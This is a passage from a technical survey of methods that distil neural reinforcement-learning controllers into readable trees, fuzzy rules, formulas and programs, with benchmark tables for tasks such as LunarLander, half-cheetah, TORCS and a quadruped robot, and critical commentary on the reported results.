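Paleja, Niu and colleagues compared fixed and linear leaves on two standard control tasks and four driving tasks. In three of the driving tasks, one car has to smooth the flow of simulated human drivers around a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure-8 track. The table shows average returns over five training runs. The extracted trees were trained with DAgger to imitate the largest network.

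| Task | Extracted tree, fixed outputs | ICCT, fixed outputs | ICCT, 2 features per formula | ICCT, all features | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 777 | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 192 | 258 | 301 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 395 | 374 | 459 | 477 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring | 122 | 121 | 122 | 121 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,249 | 1,272 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,012 |
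| Figure-8 | 1,114 | 1,004 | 1,089 | 994 | 1,104 |

Linear formulas helped most on the first three tasks, where the controller has to balance, land or steer. On the inverted pendulum, 32 leaves with fixed outputs did slightly worse than two leaves with full formulas, which take 13 numbers in total. On LunarLander, fixed outputs needed 32 leaves to earn 192, just short of the 200 that counts as a successful landing, while eight leaves with two-feature formulas earned 258.

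In the traffic tasks, by contrast, all the methods in the table earned almost the same return on the single-lane ring, and the extracted tree with fixed outputs had the highest return on the figure-8 track. Formulas that used every feature did worse than two-feature formulas on the multi-lane ring and the figure-8 track. The features there are the positions and speeds of all the cars, so a full formula contains many terms that may have little to do with the right action.

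Paleja, Niu and colleagues also varied the number of features per formula and the number of leaves separately on LunarLander. With eight leaves, adding features to the formulas steadily raised the return. Going from 2 to 32 leaves with two features per formula raised it only slightly. This fits the idea that the remaining error comes from what a rule outputs rather than from how finely the tree divides the states.

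The advantage of up to 33% over neural networks comes from the multi-lane ring task, where the best ICCT is compared with the average of three networks of different sizes. The ICCT scored 1,281, and the networks scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012, an average of 966. Compared with the best network, the ICCT's advantage is only about 3%. The 300-fold to 600-fold reduction in parameters likewise refers to the largest network, which had 83,458 parameters on this task. The best network had 3,266 parameters, about 12 times the ICCT's 269. It is still impressive that such a small tree matched the networks, but the evidence supports a claim of equal performance much better than a claim of a one-third advantage.

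One leaf of a LunarLander tree shows what the rules look like. If the left leg isn't touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above zero, then

main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engine = 9.8 × angle − 0.5.

LunarLander accepts commands between −1 and 1. If the simulator clips commands outside these limits, the side-engine command varies with the angle only between about −0.05 and 0.15 radians, a range of roughly 12 degrees. Outside this range, the rule commands full thrust in one direction or the other. Steep formulas like this one are therefore close to a choice between two fixed outputs, with a short ramp between them.

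The experimenters also ran an ICCT on one of 14 small physical robot cars on a figure-8 track, with a display that highlighted the active branch of the tree. The demonstration showed that such a tree can run on hardware, but it included no measured comparison. Paleja and colleagues' 2023 paper adds a proof that ICCTs can approximate any continuous policy as closely as desired, even with fixed outputs. The proof sets no limit on the number of leaves, so the tree might be too large to read.

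### Fitting formulas to a teacher

*ORCAID* is an extraction method in the strict sense because it starts from a trained network. It produces rules with oblique conditions and linear outputs.

1. **Collect states.** The program runs the teacher and groups the visited states into clusters. It then draws new states at random around the cluster centres and records the teacher's action in each. Every centre has the same chance of selection, so states that the teacher visits very often, such as those near the start of a run, don't dominate the data.
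2. **Split the states.** For each candidate boundary, the program fits linear formulas separately to the states on either side. It scores the boundary by the mean squared error of these formulas, weighted by the number of states on each side:

   score = (n_left/n) × error_left + (n_right/n) × error_right.

The program chooses the boundary with the lowest score and repeats the process on each side. It stops when the formulas fit well enough or the tree reaches its maximum depth. In each leaf, it then fits one formula per motor by least squares and shortens each formula by removing features whose coefficients are tiny or whose removal barely increases the error. If a single set of formulas fits two neighbouring leaves almost as well as their separate formulas did, the program merges the leaves into one rule. It joins their conditions with "or" and simplifies the result using a standard method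 from logic.

Because of the scoring in step 2, *ORCAID* splits where the action's rate of change shifts, whereas a tree with fixed outputs splits wherever the action changes a lot, even at a constant rate. If the teacher's action were a linear function of the state across the whole state space, such a tree would need many leaves to approximate it, but *ORCAID* would describe it with a single formula.

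On the continuous version of Mountain Car, a three-level tree shrinks to two rules after merging. They use three tests, c₀, c₂ and c₃, on the position x and velocity v, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- If c₀, c₂ or c₃ holds, force = 0.8x + 0.4.
- Otherwise, force = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

These two rules contain 16 elements by the paper's count and perform as well as the teacher. The first formula always gives a value of at least 0.4, which is a push to the right, and the second always gives at most −0.3, which is a push to the left. The policy is therefore again a choice between left and right, and the formulas only adjust how hard to push.

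### Nine control tasks

The *ORCAID* experiments cover nine tasks, with up to 17 features and 6 motors. The comparison includes three other kinds of surrogate:

- CART trees have axis-aligned splits and fixed outputs.
- Cubist, an established rule learner, has axis-aligned conditions and linear outputs, with a separate set of rules for each motor.
- RuleFit has a single linear formula for the whole state space and adds yes-or-no rules to it as extra features.

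All four methods sampled states in the same way and used the same DAgger loop. The table gives the return as a percentage of the teacher's, with the model size in brackets. Each figure is an average over nine runs, with three surrogates for each of three teachers. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to touch a target.

| Task | ORCAID | CART tree | Cubist | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, continuous | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) |
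| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) |
| LunarLander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) |
| Inverted pendulum | 84% (19) | 85% (848) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 56% (3,328) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) |
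| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) |

The inverted double pendulum, two poles hinged end to end on a cart, shows the weakness of fixed outputs most clearly. The CART trees reached about 5% of the teacher's return whether they had 4 levels or 20. Their squared error fell by more than 40% over this range, but the poles still toppled. *ORCAID* reached 19% with one level, 43% with two and 103% with three. Cubist had the same average error as *ORCAID* but reached only 69%, and its results varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that tiny deviations in the force greatly affect the poles' stability, so two surrogates with equal average fidelity can perform very differently.

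On the single inverted pendulum, four rules were too many for Cubist. When the experimenters limited it to one rule, a linear formula with four numbers, it earned 101% of the teacher's return. With four rules, its squared error was less than half as large, but it earned only 82% of the return. The estimates are noisy, with standard errors of 5 and 12 points. Still, one formula is clearly enough to balance a single pole, and using four rules understated how well Cubist can do on this task.

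The results are less convincing on Half-cheetah, the largest task. *ORCAID* improved steadily as the tree grew from one level to six, but it fell short of the teacher. The paper's summary gives 78% for the six-level model, while a more detailed table gives 84% for a model of the same depth and size, and the paper does not explain the difference. Cubist reached 85% with a model more than twice as large. A person could not read either model from start to finish.

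The half-cheetah comparison with CART is also weaker evidence against fixed outputs than it looks. *ORCAID* measures a tree's size by adding up, for every leaf, the number of features and the leaf's depth. With 17 features, a size of 6,032 means at most about 335 leaves. VIPER's 9,757-node tree, which also used fixed outputs and nearly matched its teacher, had about 4,900 leaves. The 47% therefore shows only that a few hundred fixed outputs are too few for a running robot.

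This way of counting also makes trees look bigger than they are. A tree with 335 leaves and 6 motors stores about 2,700 numbers: 2,010 outputs, plus a feature and a threshold for each of its 334 tests. That is fewer than the 3,215 in *ORCAID*'s model. The difference in size is more convincing for small trees on simple tasks, because *ORCAID* needs only a handful of rules there.

*ORCAID* changes both the splits and the outputs, so the table can't show how much the linear formulas contribute. A separate test on Pendulum measures this by replacing the formulas with averages and keeping everything else the same.

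| Surrogate for Pendulum | Return with 2 levels | Return with 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned splits, fixed outputs (CART) | 54% | 69% |
| Oblique splits, fixed outputs | 65% | 85% |
| Oblique splits, linear formulas (ORCAID) | 88% | 92% |

With two levels, the formulas add 23 points, about twice as much as the oblique splits. With four levels, they add only seven, because extra leaves can partly make up for fixed outputs. On Swimmer, the formulas add three to seven points. The models with formulas were also smaller, even though each formula takes more numbers than an average. On Pendulum with four levels, the size was 92 with formulas and 121 without. A likely reason is that branches stop growing as soon as a formula fits well, and more leaves can share the same formula. Without the merging and simplifying step, the Pendulum model would have had a size of 130 for the same return.

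The formulas make each rule slower to read. In a two-rule model of Swimmer, which has two motors, the formula for one torque is the sum of a constant and seven weighted angles and velocities. According to the paper, tasks with more than 17 features may require designers to select or compress the features first.

### Blending neighbouring rules

Fuzzy rules can remove the remaining jumps at the borders. A fuzzy rule's condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, and several rules can apply at once. The final action is a weighted average of their outputs. Takagi-Sugeno-Kang rules are fuzzy rules whose outputs are linear formulas.

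Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, extracted such rules from a network that controls the continuous version of LunarLander. They divided the recorded states into clusters and made one rule per cluster. Each rule stores the cluster's centre c and spread σ for every feature. In the triangular version, the degree to which a feature value s fits the rule is

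μ = max(0, 1 − |s − c| / 1.5σ).

This is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1.5σ. The rule's strength is the product of these degrees over all eight features, so the rule drops out completely if a single feature is too far away. The action is

action = (strength₁ × output₁ + strength₂ × output₂ + …) / (strength₁ + strength₂ + …).

Suppose two rules apply with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2, and their formulas give 0.5 and −0.1. The action is then (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.35. As the lander moves toward the second rule's centre, that rule gains weight and the action shifts smoothly. This works only where rules overlap. If no rule applies, the formula divides zero by zero. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) version avoids such gaps because every rule has some influence everywhere, but a reader then has to consider all the rules for every action.

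Araballi and colleagues recorded 5,000 state-action pairs, kept 20% of them for testing, and repeated each experiment five times. They measured fidelity, squared error, and how far the surrogate's runs diverge from the teacher's when both start in the same state. They calculated this divergence with dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in timing. Lower values mean the runs are more similar.

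| Surrogate | Fidelity | Squared error | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with up to 16 leaves | 60.1% | 0.0074 | 1.32 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, triangular | 81.5% | 0.0053 | 1.05 |
| 16 fuzzy rules, Gaussian | 81.4% | 0.0037 | 0.87 |
| Small network with 32 neurons | 96.8% | 0.0016 | 0.55 |

Araballi and colleagues conclude that blended formulas are better than fixed outputs, but the fuzzy rules in their comparison have far more parameters than the tree. Each rule has two formulas, one per engine, each with eight slopes and a constant. That makes 18 output coefficients per rule and 288 for 16 rules, compared with 32 fixed outputs in a 16-leaf tree. A tree would need 144 leaves to have 288 outputs, and the study didn't test one. The fuzzy rules also need 256 numbers for their centres and spreads, for a total of 544. The small network is more accurate than the 16 rules, and if it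 has a single layer of 32 neurons, it's also smaller, with 354 parameters.

The best evidence for the method comes from a version with fewer rules. With four triangular rules, fidelity rose to 97.8% and the squared error fell to 0.0007, better than the small network. These four rules have 72 output coefficients and 136 numbers in total, so a tree with about 34 leaves would be a fair comparison. Doubling the number of leaves seems unlikely to raise a tree's fidelity from 60% to 98%, though this would have to be tested.

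Fidelity drops from 97.8% with four rules to 95.8% with eight and 81.5% with 16, which is strange because smaller regions should make linear formulas more accurate. Araballi and colleagues suggest that extra rules fit noise or break up natural modes of behaviour. Gaps between the triangles can't be the main reason, because the Gaussian rules have no gaps and did no better with 16 rules. The clusters might be in the wrong places, because the method groups states by how close they are to each other and doesn't use the teacher's actions. *ORCAID*, by contrast, places its boundaries where the formulas fit best.

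The study also proposes three measures of how clear the rules are. One of them, activation density, is the sum of the squares of the rules' shares in an action. It equals 1 when one rule determines the action and 1/N when N rules contribute equally. The triangular rules averaged 0.81 and the Gaussian rules 0.72, which confirms that triangles leave fewer rules to consider. The paper's worked example doesn't match the formula for activation density. Two rules with strengths of 0.7 and 0.28 should give about 0.59, but the paper gives 0.89.

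Coverage is the best degree of fit among the rules for each feature of each test state, averaged over all features and states. It was 0.93 for the triangular rules and 0.97 for the Gaussian ones. But each feature is scored separately, so a state can score well even if no single rule fits all its features. Action granularity is the variance of the constant terms in the rules' formulas, and it is meant to show whether the rules prescribe different actions. It ignores the slopes, so two rules with the same constant would count as identical even if they responded to a tilt in opposite ways.

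The study reports no returns for the surrogates, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the fuzzy rules can land the spacecraft. The printed rules also leave out the slopes and give each engine a fixed number. One rule applies when the lander is to the left of the target and drifting further left, and it sets the side engine to 0.71. Another applies when the lander is far to the left, and it sets the side engine to −1.74. The paper describes both as corrections to the right, but the two numbers have opposite signs, and the second lies outside the engine's range of −1 to 1.

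## Formulas and programs for robots with many joints

Trees and fuzzy rules divide the state space into regions, even when each region has its own formula. The alternative is one formula or short program that computes the action in every state. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits recorded data, without fixing its form in advance. Program synthesis does the same for programs, which can also contain if-then branches and refer to earlier sensor readings.

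The appeal is that a formula's length doesn't have to grow with the number of features. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, found this formula for a version of CartPole where the force can take any value:

force = 17.17θ + 1.2ω.

The formula achieves the maximum return and does not use the cart's position or velocity. Dividing it by its largest weight gives θ + 0.07ω, which is close to the θ + 0.08ω and θ + 0.05ω at the core of the two oblique rules that Engelhardt and colleagues extracted. Finding such a formula is the hard part.

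### Counting the candidates

Take formulas that contain only inputs and operators that combine two values, such as +, − and ×. If inputs appear in n places, the formula has n − 1 operators, and three choices determine it:

- Brackets can group the n inputs in Catalan(n − 1) ways. For three inputs there are two, (x ∘ y) ∘ z and x ∘ (y ∘ z), and for five inputs there are 14.
- With b operators to choose from, there are b^(n−1) ways to fill the operator positions.
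- With v different inputs to choose from, there are v^n ways to fill the input positions.

The number of candidates is therefore

Catalan(n − 1) × b^(n−1) × v^n.

With n = 5, b = 3 and v = 4, this is 14 × 81 × 1,024, or about 1.2 million. The table shows the totals for more inputs or longer formulas, always with three operators.

| Inputs available | 5 input positions | 10 input positions |
|---|---|---|
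| 4 (CartPole) | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^14 |
| 17 (half-cheetah) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| 40 (a legged robot) | 1.2 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 180 (an industrial plant, below) | 2.1 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^30 |

The count includes x + y and y + x as separate formulas, but it leaves out constants, and most useful formulas need several. These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier box counts, because the 10^17 boxes for half-cheetah were all part of one policy, whereas here the reader sees only the winning formula.

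The length of the formula matters more than the number of inputs. Having ten times as many inputs multiplies the count for five positions by 100,000. With 40 inputs, each extra position multiplies the count by up to 480, so the search is feasible only if a short formula works.

Searching for formulas is harder when a robot has several motors. If the experimenter judges formulas by their return, every motor needs a formula before the robot can move. For a robot with 12 motors and 40 inputs, there are (1.2 × 10^11)^12 possible combinations of formulas, more than 10^132. A neural teacher provides a separate target for each motor, which splits the problem into 12 independent searches. This is a strong reason to imitate a teacher, but imitation has worked poorly for formulas.

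### Breeding formulas

In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler evolve formulas from a random starting set. Their program swaps pieces between pairs of good formulas, adjusts constants at random and simplifies the results. New random formulas make up 30% of each generation, which keeps the population varied. The program reports the best formula at each level of complexity, where an input, a constant or a plus sign counts as one point, a division as two and an if-then branch as five.

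Testing bad formulas on a real machine would be dangerous, so the experimenters tested them on a neural network that predicts how the machine would respond. They compared formulas evolved to earn a high return in this model with formulas evolved to imitate a neural policy.

On Mountain Car, which has two inputs, both kinds of formula worked about equally well. On CartPole, which has four, the formulas bred for return were better at almost every level of complexity. The third task was a simulated industrial plant with three continuous controls, random effects and delayed responses. The controller can't observe the plant's full state, so it receives six readings from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 inputs. The copies failed completely on this task, while the formulas bred for return outperformed the neural teacher at a complexity of 11 points or more. The search tried at most a million of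 the 10^14 candidates in the table for this task.

So a short formula is still possible with 180 inputs. Independent runs also arrived at similar formulas for the plant. For example, the change in one control always depended on that control's value two to four steps earlier and on an outside load. Hein and colleagues think the neural teacher had learned to exploit errors in the predictive model, which a simple formula can't do as easily.

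### Training a network to produce the formula

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), by Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, uses a network to write formulas one symbol at a time instead of breeding them. The formula's return is the network's reward, so symbols that appear in successful formulas become more likely. For robots with several motors, the method, called deep symbolic policy (DSP), starts from a neural teacher and replaces its outputs with formulas one motor at a time, while the teacher runs the remaining motors. This avoids searching for all the formulas at once.

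Guo and colleagues' method, ESPL, trains the formula without a neural teacher. It uses a network whose units compute sines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients instead of ReLUs. Written out in full, this network would be an enormous formula. To shorten it, ESPL gives each connection a learned probability of being active, and training lowers the sum of these probabilities until only a few connections remain.

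The table compares both methods with the best of seven neural policies. The imitation column shows formulas that symbolic regression fitted to recordings of a neural teacher. Length is the average number of operators, constants and inputs per motor.

| Task | Motors | Best network | Imitation | DSP | ESPL | ESPL formula length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | −145 | −1,207 | −155 | −152 | 7 |
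| Inverted double pendulum | 1 | 9,360 | 637 | 9,150 | 9,360 | 15 |
| LunarLander | 2 | 277 | 56 | 261 | 284 | 16.5 |
| Hopper | 3 | 2,744 | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 24.6 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 314 | −111 | 312 | 309 | 17 |

BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot with a motor in each hip and knee. Both methods found formulas that control it without a neural network and nearly match the best neural policy. Hopper was harder, and ESPL reached only about 89% of the best network's return on it.

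Guo and colleagues claim that ESPL needs thousands of times fewer practice runs than DSP. This holds for the tasks with one motor, where ESPL used 500 runs and DSP used two million. On the tasks with more motors, ESPL still used 133 to 400 times fewer runs (1,000 to 3,000, compared with 400,000 for DSP). However, ESPL's formulas for Hopper are about twice as long as DSP's.

Some of the formulas are readable. ESPL's formula for the main engine in LunarLander, with vertical velocity v and height h, is

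engine = (0.14 − 2.57v)(0.48 − 0.68 log(h/2)) − 1.44.

The first factor grows as the lander falls faster, and the second grows as it nears the ground. At a speed of −0.5 and a height of 1, the result is −0.08, and the engine stays off. At the same speed and a height of 0.2, the result is 1.5, which is more than full power. The engine therefore brakes a fast descent close to the ground.

The formula for BipedalWalker's fourth motor is much less clear:

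torque = −0.28 + (5.64s₃ − 3.32s₁₂ + 0.29s₂₂ − 2.46) / (3.26s₂₃ − 1.45).

In the simulator's usual order of inputs, s₃ is the forward speed, s₁₂ is a knee angle, and s₂₂ and s₂₃ are distances from a lidar sensor. There is no obvious physical reason to divide by a function of a lidar distance. During training, ESPL's division returns zero unless the denominator is above a small positive limit. If the final policy keeps this safeguard, the whole fraction becomes zero when s₂₃ falls below about 0.44, which the printed formula doesn't show. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that formulas become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex.

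The results in the imitation column match the breakdown that Hein and colleagues found on the plant. In both experiments, however, the training data came only from the teacher's own runs, so it included no examples of how to recover from the formulas' mistakes. The failures could come from the data rather than from the formulas.

Even a very simple formula can control some robots with more joints. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, cite a 2018 result that linear policies can solve tasks in MuJoCo, the simulator behind half-cheetah. A linear policy for half-cheetah would have only 102 slopes, 17 for each of its six motors. But when Kohler and colleagues copied neural teachers for MuJoCo robots into about 5,000 smaller policies, the copies on average didn't match their teachers. The copies included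 small neural networks as well as linear policies and trees, so the simplicity of the formulas can't fully explain the gap.

### Programs for a racing car

Engineers often know roughly what a controller should look like, and program synthesis can use this knowledge. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) start from a sketch, a grammar that defines which programs the search may consider. They tested this on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with 29 sensors and two outputs, acceleration and steering. Their sketch allows if-then branches that switch between proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which are proportional-derivative controllers with an added term for the sum of recent errors.

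The search first records a neural teacher driving a lap. It then lists program templates from shortest to longest, tunes their constants to match the teacher's actions, and starts from the program with the highest return. In each later round, it adds data from the current program's own driving, as DAgger does, and looks for a similar program that fits all the data better. It stops when the return no longer improves.

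The resulting acceleration program uses only two sensors, engine speed r and the car's position across the track:

- The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.
- Acceleration = 3.97 × (target − r) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous r − r).

The position sensor runs from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other. On a track ten metres wide, the condition holds only within half a centimetre of the centre line, so the target is probably almost always 0.40. In practice, the program is therefore close to a single PID controller that holds a steady engine speed.

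Verma and colleagues reported that such programs transfer to unfamiliar tracks better than neural policies. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks. The table shows lap times and the share of these new networks that finished each unfamiliar track.

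| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The cautious networks often completed the unfamiliar tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group. This undermines the claim that programs transfer better because they are programs. But the networks were hard to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. The percentages include only these successful networks, so the 100% figures come from only four networks.

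*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later kept the neural teacher close to policies that a program can express, and *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) removed the teacher. A language model can also draft a control program from a description of the task. The draft can replace the sketch and much of the enumeration, but someone still has to tune the constants and test the program on the robot.

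TORCS is a favourable case because engineers already know that PID control suits driving. A walking robot has to coordinate many more outputs, and it is less obvious what to put in the sketch.

### Formulas for a four-legged robot

Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, tried to extract readable policies for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with a hip, thigh and calf joint in each leg. They ran all the tests in simulation. The policy sets a target position for each of the 12 joints 50 times a second, and a standard controller in each joint turns the target into a torque. Joint positions, velocities and previous targets alone make up 36 of the policy's inputs. It also receives information such as foot heights, the commanded speed and the gait phase.

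The experimenters trained one neural teacher for each of four gaits (walk, trot, pace and bound), using 205 simulated hours per teacher. The data for extraction covered only ten minutes per gait, in 30 runs of 20 seconds.

Acero and Li collected this data with a modified version of DAgger, in which the teacher controls every nth step of a run and the surrogate controls the others. At first n is 1, so the teacher controls every step. After every four runs, n rises by one, until the teacher controls only every eighth step. This gradually exposes the surrogate to the effects of its own mistakes, while the teacher keeps the robot from falling. Without this modification, they got unstable gaits.

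They fitted three kinds of surrogate:

- **Gradient boosting machines** add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.
- **Explainable boosting machines** add up one curve for each feature, along with a few terms that depend on two features. A reader can plot every curve and term.
- **Symbolic regression** breeds formulas from addition, subtraction, multiplication, squares, cubes, sines and a function called tanh, with a limit of 90 on their complexity.

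The table shows R² on held-out data. R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the teacher's average action.

| Surrogate | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Explainable boosting | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Formulas | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

When the surrogates controlled the robot on their own, both kinds of boosted model kept all four gaits stable for the full run. Some outperformed their teachers, by over 10% for the gradient-boosted walk and by 2% to 7% for the other gaits, mostly because they followed the speed commands better. The formulas lasted at most a couple of gait cycles.

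When the teacher controlled every other step, the formulas beat the alternatives by 12% on pace and 10% on bound. Their performance fell sharply once the teacher controlled fewer than one step in six for walk and trot, or one in four for pace and bound. The teacher therefore had to correct them roughly 8 to 12 times per second.

Unlike in the earlier imitation experiments, the training data included states that the formulas themselves had reached, so training only on the teacher's states can't explain this failure. The low R² is a more likely explanation, since the formulas left about 27% to 34% of the variation in the teacher's actions unexplained. Still, the teacher had acted at least every eighth step in all the training runs, so no surrogate had run alone during training, and the boosted models coped with this change while the formulas didn't.

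The experiment doesn't rule out a short formula that can make the A1 walk. A formula with 45 input positions and 44 operators has 89 elements, just under the limit. With three operators and 36 inputs to choose from, there are more than 10^114 such formulas, and the search ran for only 20 rounds per fit. Acero and Li say that longer searches might help but take a lot of time. Their formulas were also evolved to copy the teacher, whereas the successful formulas for BipedalWalker and the industrial plant were selected for their return.

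The models that ran the robot alone are not short. Acero and Li used a standard software library with its default settings. Under these, its basic boosting method builds 100 trees for each output, which would mean 1,200 trees for 12 joints. A reader can inspect each tree, but no single tree determines an action.

### When the most important input is the previous action

Acero and Li also measured which inputs matter most to the boosted models. For the walk, trot and bound gaits, the top input for every type of joint was a previous action, meaning a target the policy set one step earlier. For the pace gait, foot height or gait timing sometimes ranked first.

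This says little about why the robot moves as it does. A joint's target usually changes only slightly in a fiftieth of a second, so the last target is a good guess for the next one. Suppose that a policy follows the rule

new target = 0.9 × previous target + 0.1 × g(s),

where g(s) depends on the robot's sensors. The previous target has by far the largest weight. But the previous target came from the same rule, and substituting the rule into itself repeatedly gives

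new target = 0.1 × [g(now) + 0.9 × g(one step ago) + 0.81 × g(two steps ago) + …].

Apart from the starting position, whose effect fades, the whole movement comes from g. If g were always zero, every target would shrink by half within seven steps, or 0.14 seconds, and the robot would stop walking. An importance score for the previous action mainly shows that the policy produces smooth movement. To explain the gait, someone would have to trace the previous actions back to the sensor readings that produced them.

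The rankings also depend on the surrogate. Gradient boosting and explainable boosting copied the teacher almost equally well, yet they ranked the inputs differently. If several inputs carry similar information, two models can use different ones and still choose nearly the same actions, so neither ranking shows which inputs the teacher used.

Individual terms can be more informative. In the explainable model for trotting, one term in the front left hip's action depends on the hind right thigh's previous target and current position. The term is close to zero unless the target and position have opposite signs, in which case it pushes the hip in the direction of the thigh's target. The further the thigh lags behind its target, the more torque its controller applies. The term might therefore adjust one leg when the diagonally opposite leg is under load. An experimenter could test this by adding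 weight to the hind right leg in simulation and checking whether the hip responds as expected.

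## Cameras, lidar and the search for meaningful features

The rules discussed so far mostly test quantities that people can name, such as a pole's angle, a car's speed or the height of a foot. A simulator supplies these numbers directly. A robot that navigates by camera or lidar starts with thousands of brightness values or hundreds of distances, and someone has to turn these into named features before a rule based on them can explain anything.

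### Rules about pixels and rays

Agents for Atari games usually receive the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A decision tree can test any of these numbers, so one of its rules might be "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6, move up". A person could carry out this rule by hand, but pixel 4,017 is only a spot in the 48th row of the picture, where the ball, a paddle or the background could appear. The tree also needs another rule when the ball moves one pixel to the side.

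In a picture of this size, the ball can be in 7,056 places and the paddle at up to 84 heights, for a total of up to 592,704 combinations. To tell whether the ball is above the paddle, a tree that tests pixels has to cover these combinations piece by piece, while a tree that has the heights of the ball and paddle as features needs only one oblique split.

Lidar rays are somewhat easier to interpret because each reading is a distance. If a lidar has 360 rays, one per degree, the rule "if ray 212 is shorter than 0.8 metres, turn left" refers to something nearby in a known direction, but a reader can't tell from it whether that is a wall, a chair or a person. The rule is also fragile. A table leg 10 centimetres wide covers only about three rays from two metres away, so a slight turn of the robot moves the leg onto rays that the rule doesn't test.

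### From raw input to named features

The usual remedy is to put a layer of named features between the sensor and the rules. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this in three steps with agents they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents):

1. An object extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects with properties such as class, position, size and colour.
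2. A relation extractor applies fixed functions to these objects, for example to compute the distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. An action selector chooses the action from the resulting numbers. The experimenters first train a small neural network for this step, then distil it into a decision tree.

The named features are a bottleneck because the tree receives no other input. A person can read the second and third steps, but the object extractor is normally a neural network that nobody can read. Suppose a car follows the rule "if a pedestrian is within ten metres, brake" and hits a pedestrian whom the detector missed. The rule worked as written and can't explain the accident. Such rules explain what the controller does with detected objects, but not why the detector found those objects and no others.

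Missed objects also affect the features computed from them. Calculating an object's speed, for example, requires its position in two frames. If a detector finds the ball in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, it has both positions only about 90% of the time.

A feature may also measure something other than what its label suggests. A network trained to estimate the distance to a pedestrian might partly respond to the pavement, if pavements and pedestrians nearly always appeared together in its training images. A rule using that feature would still contain the word "pedestrian", but the car would sometimes brake when there was a pavement and no pedestrian.

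The features can also leave out something that the teacher used. In the Atari game MsPacman, colour distinguishes ghosts that the player can eat from dangerous ones. Suppose the features include the ghosts' positions but not their colours, and that in states with a certain set of positions the teacher flees 70% of the time and attacks 30% of the time. Any rule based on these features has to prescribe one action for all of those states, so it can match the teacher in at most 70% of them. In general,

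highest possible fidelity = Σ P(z) × (the share of the teacher's most common action when the features equal z),

where the sum runs over all combinations of feature values z, and P(z) is the share of states with that combination. Adding leaves can't raise this limit. A designer can estimate it by training a large network on the same features. If the network has plenty of data and still can't match the teacher, the features are probably missing something.

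### Object-based agents on Atari

Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots on nine Atari games. For the main comparison, they took the objects from OCAtari, a tool that supplies the true position of every object, so detection errors didn't affect the scores. They trained each agent on 20 million frames and averaged three training runs. After people removed irrelevant features, the trees scored about as well as networks that learned from pixels, or better.

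The named features also exposed a flaw in Pong agents. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can do well by tracking the paddle instead of the ball. When the experimenters made the opponent invisible, the pixel-based agent could no longer catch the ball, although maps of the pixels that mattered most to it had looked sensible. In a SCoBot, this dependence appears as a distance to the opponent's paddle, which a person can find and remove. After Delfosse and colleagues removed it, the new agents relied on the ball.

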